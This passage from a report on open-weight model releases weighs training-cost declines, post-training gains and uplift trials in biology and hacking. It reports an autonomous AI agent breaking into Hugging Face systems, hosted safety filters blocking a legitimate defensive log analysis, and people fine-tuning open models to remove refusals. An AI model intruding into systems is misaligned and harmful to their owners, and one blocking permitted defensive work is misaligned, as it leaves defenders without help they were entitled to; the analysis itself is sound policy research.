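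A switch like the one from LSTMs to Transformers can save money only once, and today's leading models are already Transformers. Without that switch, the 3,360-fold saving from 2017 to 2023 shrinks to about 9.5-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the actor with $1 million would wait more than eleven years. This is too pessimistic as a forecast because it leaves out cheaper chips, better data, distillation and everything learned since 2023. But it does show that training costs may fall more slowly from today's models than they did from older ones.

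Small actors also depend on others to find the next improvement. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For innovations that took substantial resources to develop, the resources required doubled each year. But Barnett finds that limits on computation alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so small actors should still have new methods to copy if the inventors publish them.

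### The price of use is a different number

The waiting-time formula uses the cost of training, but reports that AI is getting cheaper usually refer to the price of using a finished model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that this price, for a given benchmark score, had been falling about 13-fold a year. Using that rate in the formula would wrongly give a wait of 1.8 years for the actor with $1 million.

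The cost of training a model and the price of using it can move separately. A developer can spend more on training a small model so that it is cheaper to run, or distil it from a large model that was expensive to train. Either choice lowers the price of use without making it cheaper for an outsider to build an equivalent from scratch. Providers may also cut their prices to compete with each other.

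In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They combined old price lists with the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a low price per token but use so many that each answer costs more. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The researchers then looked only at open models, which anyone can host, to remove the effect of profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

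Over the same period, the cost of running the newest leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. The capability people could get on a fixed budget therefore improved more slowly than the best scores. On a test of graduate-level science, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question.

Better software and chips can make a model cheap enough to run on a budget that was too small when it was released. For someone who already has the weights, this raises the capability floor at that budget without a new release.

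### What money does not buy

The waiting time is a lower limit because $C$ usually means the cost of one successful training run, and developers also pay for experiments and failed runs. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with one older training algorithm when they processed more than 128 examples at a time. An inexperienced newcomer is likely to make more such mistakes than the original developer did.

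If the whole project costs $m$ times as much as the final run, the wait becomes

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B) + \ln m}{\ln g}.$$

If half of all runs fail, an actor needs two on average, which adds about five months to the wait at $g = 6$ and nearly eight at $g = 3$. This delay is the same for a $1 million model as for a $100 million one. Other delays do not shrink as training gets cheaper. Hiring a team, securing chips and collecting data could easily take a year, which would nearly double the shortest wait in the table.

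Skilled staff are scarce as well as expensive. Pilz and colleagues note that large developers attract many of the best researchers and often discover better methods first. These developers have also become less willing to share their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If useful methods take a year to reach outsiders, an actor who depends on them must wait a year longer to reach the same capability.

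Open developers fill some of that gap by publishing their methods. If a rule stopped them, training costs would fall more slowly for people trying to build their own models.

Data can be the main constraint in specialised fields. Much general text is on the public web, but a company's private code or a laboratory's unpublished records are not for sale. Someone who can afford the computation may therefore still be unable to train a model whose capability depends on such data.

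Most of these obstacles are smaller for someone who starts from an older open model. Its developer has already paid for the pre-training, the staff and the failed runs, so the newcomer pays only to improve it.

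## What others add to a model after its release

Anyone who downloads a model can improve it further, so its score on release day understates the capability people can get from the release. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, and four months later the software company Cognition was still getting large gains from them.

### Ways to improve a released model

Some methods change the weights. With a modest set of examples, fine-tuning can teach a model a specialist subject or a way of working. Reinforcement learning can go further, but it takes more computation and a large supply of tasks whose results a computer can check. Merging blends the weights of several models made from the same base to try to keep each one's strengths. Lambert lists merging among the innovations that could one day put open models ahead of closed ones, which suggests its effect so far has been small.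 People can also train away a model's refusals, which gives them access to knowledge it already contains.

Others can also add to a model without changing its weights. Agent software gives a model tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, and manages its work over many steps. This software can matter as much as a round of training. Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi K2.5 model solved 73.0% of the real programming problems in SWE-bench Multilingual. The same weights solved 65.1% when Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran them in its own agent software.

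Letting a model work for longer also helps. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.2 completed 29 of the test's 869 tasks with a two-hour limit and 39 with a six-hour limit.

Compression stores each weight less precisely. This usually makes a model slightly worse but lets more people run it. GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is still several times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

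### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain in mathematics is hard to compare with a ten-point gain in programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Suppose a model trained with computation $C$ gets a certain score, and an improvement made after training raises that score. Let $C'$ be the computation that a model without the improvement would have needed to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

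$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the improvement helped as much as five times the original training computation would have. Davidson and colleagues worked out the gain for techniques that other researchers had already tested. These are some of their estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
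| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent that divides up work and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
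| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The computation used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train such a model. These figures exclude staff costs.

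The large gains are often limited to a narrow set of tasks. Training a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the training computation would have, but it did not improve results on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure and did not know how large the gain from combining several techniques would be.

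Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to reasoning training about a year after OpenAI introduced o1. It compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and found a gain of about 9 on graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10, in a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more computation to train. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that about half the gain came from the training and half from thinking longer before answering. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The estimate is rough, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base.

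If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it takes about 15 months to fall tenfold, so a tenfold gain from reasoning training would equal about 15 months of progress. Most of that gain does not depend on the release of the model that received the training, because people could have given the same training to another open model.

### What post-training added to GLM-5.3

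Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 about two months after publishing the weights of GLM-5.2. According to the company's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the two models share a base model and every gain came from post-training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (a harder version) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
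| AutomationBench (automated workflows) | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (tasks completed out of 869) | 39 | 130 |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. The new model scored only seven points higher than GLM-5.2 on the older Terminal-Bench, where GLM-5.2 had little room to improve, but nearly 24 points higher on the harder version. Someone who checked only the older test would have thought that the base model could barely be improved further.

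Z.AI ran most of these tests itself, and it described the settings for GLM-5.3 more fully than those for GLM-5.2, so some of the difference may come from the set-up. But GLM-5.3 also scored seven points higher in Artificial Analysis's independent tests.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the gains came from more reinforcement learning in artificial training environments. In its launch post, quoted by Constellation Research, Z.AI describes building tasks around how engineers and researchers work. The model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. To guard against this kind of surprise, Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", meaning that a developer should take precautions before a model reaches the level of capability it considers dangerous. Developers that publish weights need this buffer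 most because they cannot recall them.

Z.AI did all this with its own staff, chips and training tasks. It would have had GLM-5.2's weights even without publishing them, so GLM-5.3 did not result from that release. But the scores show how much the published weights could still be improved, and so what another well-equipped team might have achieved with them.

Few teams are that well equipped. Lambert complains that the field generally lacks post-training recipes good enough for frontier work. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 18% named fine-tuning or customising a model as a challenge, although many of the others may never have tried it.

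### What outsiders have achieved

The best evidence of what outsiders can add to a model comes from companies that sell coding models built on open ones. According to SemiAnalysis, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI published on 27 January 2026. Cursor trained the model further on a large collection of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks in a copy of its own editor. It released the result, Composer 2, in March.

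Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 36.0 for K2.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2 on a private test made from Cursor engineers' own work. On Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, which is 8.6 points more than K2.5 scored in Cursor's software but only 0.7 more than the score Moonshot AI reported for K2.5. Cursor trained Composer 2 for its own editor, so the private test probably overstates the gain for anyone who works differently.

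Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. If so, a patient user could get most of the later capability on release day by letting the original model try many times. To test that argument, Cursor measured both the average result and the best of several attempts. Both rose during training, so the training seems to have made the model able to solve new problems, at least in coding.

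Cognition has done similar work on several open models. The table compares the originals with Cognition's versions on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, the company's own test of whether code is good enough for professional use.

| Open model | Cognition's version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7, July 2026 | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-2, September 2026 | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash, November 2026 | 21.5% | 45.5% |

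Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, argue that their result counts against a ceiling on post-training, because Moonshot AI had already put K2.7 through extensive reinforcement learning. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a smaller gain from K3, of 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. But the next version, SWE-2.1, also trained from K3, scored 41.3% on the harder FrontierCode 2.0, against 24.1% for SWE-2, which suggests that the smaller gain was not a sign of a nearby ceiling. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), the further training also raised the model's ExploitGym score from 12.1% to 27.3%, although Cognition was mainly trying to improve its coding.

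Gains like these can now take far more computation than the 1% of 2023. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the computation for Composer 2.5 went to additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was Moonshot AI's original training of K2.5, Cursor used almost six times as much computation as Moonshot AI did.

Developers with small budgets can still improve a model at a narrow task. Cognition began its reinforcement learning with 32 Nvidia H200 chips, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), and its early projects covered single skills such as searching files. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained only to find bugs. On tests like its training tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, after starting 0.09 behind on a scale from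 0 to 1. On unfamiliar tests, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29. Developers can also improve small models cheaply by distilling larger ones into them, as DeepSeek did with R1.

### Why counting derivatives does not help

The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* listed 37 compressed and three fine-tuned versions that people had made from the model. At the time, the page showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month. The compressed versions let more people run the model, but none is likely to be more capable than the original.

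The number of fine-tuned versions of a model does not show whether the best available capability has risen, because that depends only on the strongest version. Many people fine-tune a model to change its style or to suit a single company's paperwork. Download counts don't measure capability either. An automated system may fetch the same file every day, while a hosting company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Lambert, who tracks the use of open models for the ATOM Project, calls Hugging Face downloads very noisy but finds that they agree with almost every other measure of adoption, so they are useful for seeing which models people choose.

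The counts also miss some of the strongest derivatives, because their owners keep them private. Cursor and Cognition sell access to their models through their own products. Cognition promises the weights of SWE-2 Flash only to industry partners and researchers, citing the risk of cyberattacks (*Introducing SWE-2 Flash*, 2026). Outsiders may not know which open model a product came from. Moonshot AI confirmed K2.5's part in Composer 2 in response to reports about it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Willison could only guess that an earlier Cognition model was built on GLM.

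### Adding later gains to the estimate

Later gains belong in the estimate only if people could not have made them on a rival open model too. Let $A_x(t)$ be the best result that a particular user could get from open model $x$ by date $t$, including any improvements that the user could make or download by then. The release of model $m$ improves what that user can do at date $t$ by

$$\max\{0,\;A_m(t)-\max_{x\neq m}A_x(t)\},$$

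where $x$ runs over the other open models that would have been public by that date.

Suppose a new model scores 60 on release day and three months of further training bring it to 70. A rival open model starts at 57, and the same kind of training would bring it to 60 after one month and to 70 after four. The release lets people reach both 60 and 70 one month sooner, so further training raises the score everyone can reach but leaves the advance at one month.

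Better agent software and longer reasoning work on almost any model, so they mostly cancel out when a release is compared with its rivals. But Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques start to work only once a model is large enough, so a stronger model may gain more from the same technique than a weaker rival.

Cursor built Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, on the same K2.5 weights. Pan and colleagues compared it with GLM-5.2 in July 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 24.5% on FrontierCode against 25.6% for Composer 2.5, and it scored higher on the other two tests. People without K2.5 could therefore get roughly the same coding ability from GLM-5.2 once Z.AI published it, without training anything. However, the comparison comes from Cognition, a competitor of Cursor. Cognition lists Composer 2.5 at 71.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, while The Decoder gives 79.8%. If The Decoder's figure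 is right, GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute.

The evidence on Kimi K3 from Cognition's own models is more mixed. SWE-2, which is built on K3, scored 23.8% on FrontierCode 2.0. SWE-2 Flash, built on Inkling-Small, came out 55 days later and scored 24.0%, although K3 has about ten times as many weights as Inkling-Small. On that test, having K3 may have put Cognition only about two months ahead. The company might have moved faster if Inkling-Small had been its only choice, or more slowly without what it had learned from training K3. On DeepSWE, though, SWE-2 Flash scored only 60.1%, against 73.0% for SWE-2, so it had not yet matched the K3-based model there.

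The more an outsider spends on further training, the less the result depends on the release. If Cursor really did 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, the free weights saved it the other 15%. With costs falling sixfold a year, the money spent on that 85% would pay for all of the computation about 33 days later. Cursor saved more than this, since it also avoided failed runs and the months that pre-training takes. A company that can spend this much may soon not need anyone else's weights, and Cursor is already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

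A private derivative, like any closed model, does not raise the level of AI that anyone can obtain. It does show what a team with similar money and skill could make from the same weights, so its score belongs in an estimate of what such teams can obtain. For people who cannot train models, a derivative counts only once its weights are published.

The 16-fold yearly fall reported in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* already includes improvements in post-training. If an estimate of when a user could have trained an equivalent model relies on that figure, shortening the wait again for better post-training would count those improvements twice.

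## Who gains how much: states, criminals, amateurs and defenders

An intelligence agency, a criminal group and a teenager can all download a new model on the day its weights come out, but the release doesn't save them all the same number of months. Without it, the agency might have trained or stolen an equivalent model and the criminals might have distilled a closed one, while the teenager would have had to wait for another lab to release one.

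Zhang describes potential attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These affect how much an attacker gains from a release in different ways. Money largely determines how soon an attacker could train a substitute, while infrastructure determines whether they can run the released model at all. A group planning an operation over five years loses little by waiting two months, but one that wants to act next week has to use whatever is already public. Zhang finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated when they test a model for misuse, so readers can't tell which attacker a reassuring result applies to.

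### A separate calculation for each group

Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes even when a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers act mainly when a tool is easy to get. Defenders include the many people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

The model applies the earliest-substitute formula to each group separately. If group $i$ finds a substitute at a constant rate of $r_i$ per year, the chance that it would still be waiting at time $t$ is $e^{-r_i t}$. If having the model adds $q_i$ to what the group can do, the release therefore raises the group's expected capability at time $t$ by

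$$q_i\,e^{-r_i t}.$$

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. An opportunist with no other route has a rate close to zero. The table shows how much of the full gain $q_i$ the release still provides at three dates.

| Time after release | Sophisticated adversary | Defenders | Opportunist with no substitute |
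|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | Nearly 1 |

After a year, the sophisticated adversary would probably have had an equivalent anyway, so the release adds only 39% of the full gain. Defenders get half of the full gain, and opportunists get nearly all of it. The table leaves out differences in how useful the model is to each group. In Commey's example, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries ($q = 1.10$) than to defenders ($q = 0.95$), so their gains after a year are almost equal, at 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

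Commey chose these inputs to show how the model works, not as estimates. They imply much longer waits than those seen in 2026, when another lab matched the leading open model after 57 days on average. A rival's open release also reaches every group on the same day. Suppose that equivalents keep appearing at that pace, about 6.4 a year, and that Commey's rates cover only private routes, such as stealing a model or training one. The expected waits are then 50 days for adversaries, 51 for defenders and 57 for opportunists. If every lab stopped releasing open models, the expected wait would be 13 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders, and opportunists would wait indefinitely.

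Unequal access to substitutes therefore matters little for a model that several rivals are about to match, provided everyone can run the rivals' models, but it matters a great deal for a model far ahead of its open competitors or for a rule that binds all labs.

### When adversaries gain more than defenders

Commey gives examples in which the order changes. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, then after a year a release gives adversaries 82% of the full gain and defenders 22%. This could happen if closed labs gave security teams early access to their best models and kept attackers out.

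A release can also help adversaries more than defenders even if adversaries find substitutes faster, provided the model is useful enough to them. Suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders. After a year, the release adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders. Hacking might fit this pattern, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to test a repair and get it installed on every affected machine.

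Developers can try to help defenders by giving them the model privately before publishing it. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of $\mu$ a year, and adversaries find a substitute at $r_S$, the chance that protection comes first during a private period of $\tau$ years is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+r_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+r_S)\tau}\right).$$

In Commey's main example ($\mu = 2.5$, $r_S = 0.95$), a one-year period succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders ($\mu = 0.5$) and fast adversaries ($r_S = 4$), it succeeds 11% of the time, and extending the period indefinitely barely helps.

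Skilled attackers can remove a model's built-in refusals, but the refusals may deter opportunists and hinder defenders. Whether they are worth including depends on how much casual misuse they prevent and how much legitimate work they slow down.

The model makes simplifications that could change these results. It treats each group as having either an adequate substitute or none, so a partly useful one doesn't count. It also assumes that the groups don't compete for chips or learn from each other. Commey also uses the model to ask which release policy is best for society, and the answer depends heavily on the assumed ranges. Keeping the AI model under the developer's control is best in 7.7% of cases when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide.

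Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how much time and money different defenders need to get one that they can legally use;
- how long defenders take to turn access to a model into tested, working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
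- how much extra protection comes from wider participation, and whether a capability is cheaper to turn into attack or defence;
- how often hosted models block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender.

### From download to use

The basic model assumes that everyone can use a model as soon as it is published, but many people lack the hardware. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, partly for speed. Just holding K3's weights in memory at 4 bits each takes eighteen 80-gigabyte chips, while the larger of the two gpt-oss models runs on one.

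Someone who cannot use the release at all gains no advance from it. A delay in using it shortens the advance only if the substitute would have been quicker to set up. If a hospital needs three months to install and check any large model, it would get the capability three months later with either the release or the substitute, so the advance stays the same.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That lag doesn't measure how much any one release contributed, but it suggests that the capability a hobbyist can count on depends mainly on the small models that follow the large ones. Kimi K3 gave someone with a gaming computer no direct advance, although it may have helped indirectly if a developer distilled it into a smaller model.

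People without the hardware can pay a company to run the model for them. Commey cites estimates by the UK AI Security Institute that processing 100 million tokens in a simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are advertised prices, and exclude the attacker's labour and the work of getting into a real target. At such prices, an amateur who could not afford 18 accelerators can still use a large open model.

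Hosts can still monitor their customers, but a customer turned away by one host can try another, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can offer the service. Users who rent bare servers and install the model themselves avoid most of this monitoring, but they need more money and skill.

### Trials in biology

A model that is cheap to run may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much better people do when they have a model. Most recent trials used closed models. Their results can apply to an open model of similar ability, though its users can also remove its refusals.

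Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with little laboratory experience over eight weeks in summer 2025. They attempted tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

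Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but is consistent with either a moderate effect or none. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

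Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (range 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked on some problems for up to 13 hours. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

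This study was smaller. Ten people without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with such a background worked in only one condition. Participants mostly used closed models from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so a large difference in the models is unlikely to explain the gap. It is more likely that the results differed because a chatbot can answer a written question but can't handle equipment or notice a contaminated sample. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the participants were not getting the most out of them.

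*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, also concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but they could hardly have detected a difference because nearly all their participants were beginners. If the review is right, people between amateurs and experts may gain the most, and dividing users into only those two groups misses them.

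### Comparing two open models

Both of these studies compared AI with the internet alone. Before releasing its open model Beam, Reflection AI ran a small trial comparing it with another open model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an outside expert scored the plans. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with K3, but the median was zero in both groups. One person using K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

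Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was too small to support this and had no group without AI. Even if all ten people using a model had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Rare high scores also matter more here than the average, because a model that helps one amateur in ten could still be dangerous when thousands have it.

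Refusals may also explain some of the difference. On a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while K3 refused at most 35.9%. A user can train refusals away, so Beam's lower scores don't show that it would help a determined attacker less.

### Trials in hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants could use closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while they attempted three series of hacking challenges.

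Most effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the two harder series, with or without AI. On the easiest series, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. AI helped mostly at the start, so it may have given novices enough understanding or motivation to continue. Half of the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those users had to ask at least three more times, which they would not have had to do with an open model that doesn't refuse.

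Competition results point the other way. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did better with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. Hack The Box, which published the figures, did not randomly assign teams to use agents, so the weaker teams that chose them may have differed from those that didn't. The RAND trial is better evidence about who benefits from a chatbot, but agents may require different skills.

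That question soon mattered less for these challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

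The challenges had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. But the change shows how quickly an uplift trial can go out of date. People in the first study had to understand the model's advice and carry it out, whereas in the second the model did the work itself and the user's skill hardly mattered. As agents improve, the gain to amateurs may therefore rise towards the full $q_i$, even if earlier trials found almost no gain.

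These agents ran on closed models. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. If open models trail closed ones in hacking by the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured, an open model would have matched Opus 4.6 by about August or September.

### Misuse on record

Image models provide some of the clearest evidence of criminal use. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Using them this way takes little expertise, whereas a company hosting a closed model can block such requests. Offenders may therefore have had few good substitutes for open models, which would put them close to Commey's opportunists.

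Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open language models that people have fine-tuned to remove safeguards, and to some that people have trained specifically for malicious tasks. These counts don't measure how much harm anyone did with the models. A shortage of known cases doesn't show that there was little harm either, because nobody can see what people do with a model on their own machines.

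State-linked hackers use open models too. According to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI for routine work and to develop malware. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups used, but said DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customise.

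This is evidence that capable attackers find open models useful, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's releases caused the increase. The groups may have had other reasons to attack more often, and they could have used open models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI instead. If several open models are good enough for routine tasks, any one of them adds almost nothing to what attackers can do, even though open models as a whole may have made them much more productive.

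### What defenders gain

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some systems at the model library Hugging Face. OpenAI later investigated and traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own unreleased research models. The security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agent had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried sending the log to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, stayed on the company's systems.

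The closed models were not adequate substitutes for this purpose, however well they score on tests. The attack also fell within the 41 days between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, when no other lab had published an equally capable open model. Without GLM-5.2, the team would have had to use an older open model or persuade a provider to make an exception. An older model might have been good enough, and Commey notes that finding out how much GLM-5.2 contributed would take a controlled comparison.

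Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It adds that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Small organisations may find the advice hard to follow, though a commenter on the disclosure said that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers can run GLM-5.2 for this kind of work. That is plausible, because four of them have 512 gigabytes of memory in total and the model needs about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

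Defenders could get some of the same benefit without a public release. Commey suggests that providers could set up an emergency mode for identified incident responders, or a critical organisation could keep a vetted model, whose weights need not be public, on its own systems. These options would suit hospitals, power companies and others that a provider can identify in advance. A volunteer who maintains a small, widely used piece of software would probably still depend on published weights.

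## Test case: GPT-3-class models, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI presented GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and soon offered access through an API, but never published the weights. An equally good model that anyone could download appeared between two and three years later. The exact gap depends on which models count as equally good and as public.

| Model | Date | Developer | Who could get the weights | Compared with GPT-3 |
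|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | EleutherAI | Anyone | Much weaker |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | EleutherAI | Anyone | Weaker |
| OPT-175B | 3 May 2022 | Meta | Approved researchers | Similar on early tests, probably weaker |
| BLOOM | 12 July 2022 | BigScience | Anyone | Similar in size, probably weaker |
| GLM-130B | 4 August 2022 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Approved applicants | Probably slightly better |
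| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | Meta | Approved researchers, then anyone after a leak on 3 March | Clearly better |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Meta | Almost anyone who accepted the licence | Clearly better |

### From GPT-J to Llama 2

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. At first they used chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but according to VentureBeat, they judged that training a model like GPT-3 on them would take more than two years. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised them enough graphics chips for a model of GPT-3's size if they published the weights. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, said in The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* that the model could be ready as early as August. EleutherAI (2021) reported that by July the group had code that could train a model with GPT-3's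 175 billion weights, but that a worldwide chip shortage had delayed the hardware. Meanwhile the group had trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and performed about as well as one of the smaller versions of GPT-3.

Training on the CoreWeave chips finally produced GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) described it as the largest public model they knew of that uses all its weights for every piece of text.

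Meta built OPT-175B as a copy of GPT-3 and gave the full-size weights only to researchers it approved. Ten weeks later, BigScience released BLOOM, which anyone could download. BigScience was an international project organised by the company Hugging Face, and the French state provided computing time. GLM-130B's developers announced that its weights were public, but in October 2022 people still had to apply for them.

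With LLaMA, Meta trained smaller models on much more text and reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta again limited access to approved researchers, but a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and copies spread too widely for Meta to recall them. Meta offered the Llama 2 weights itself and allowed most commercial uses.

### What Cottier's study measured

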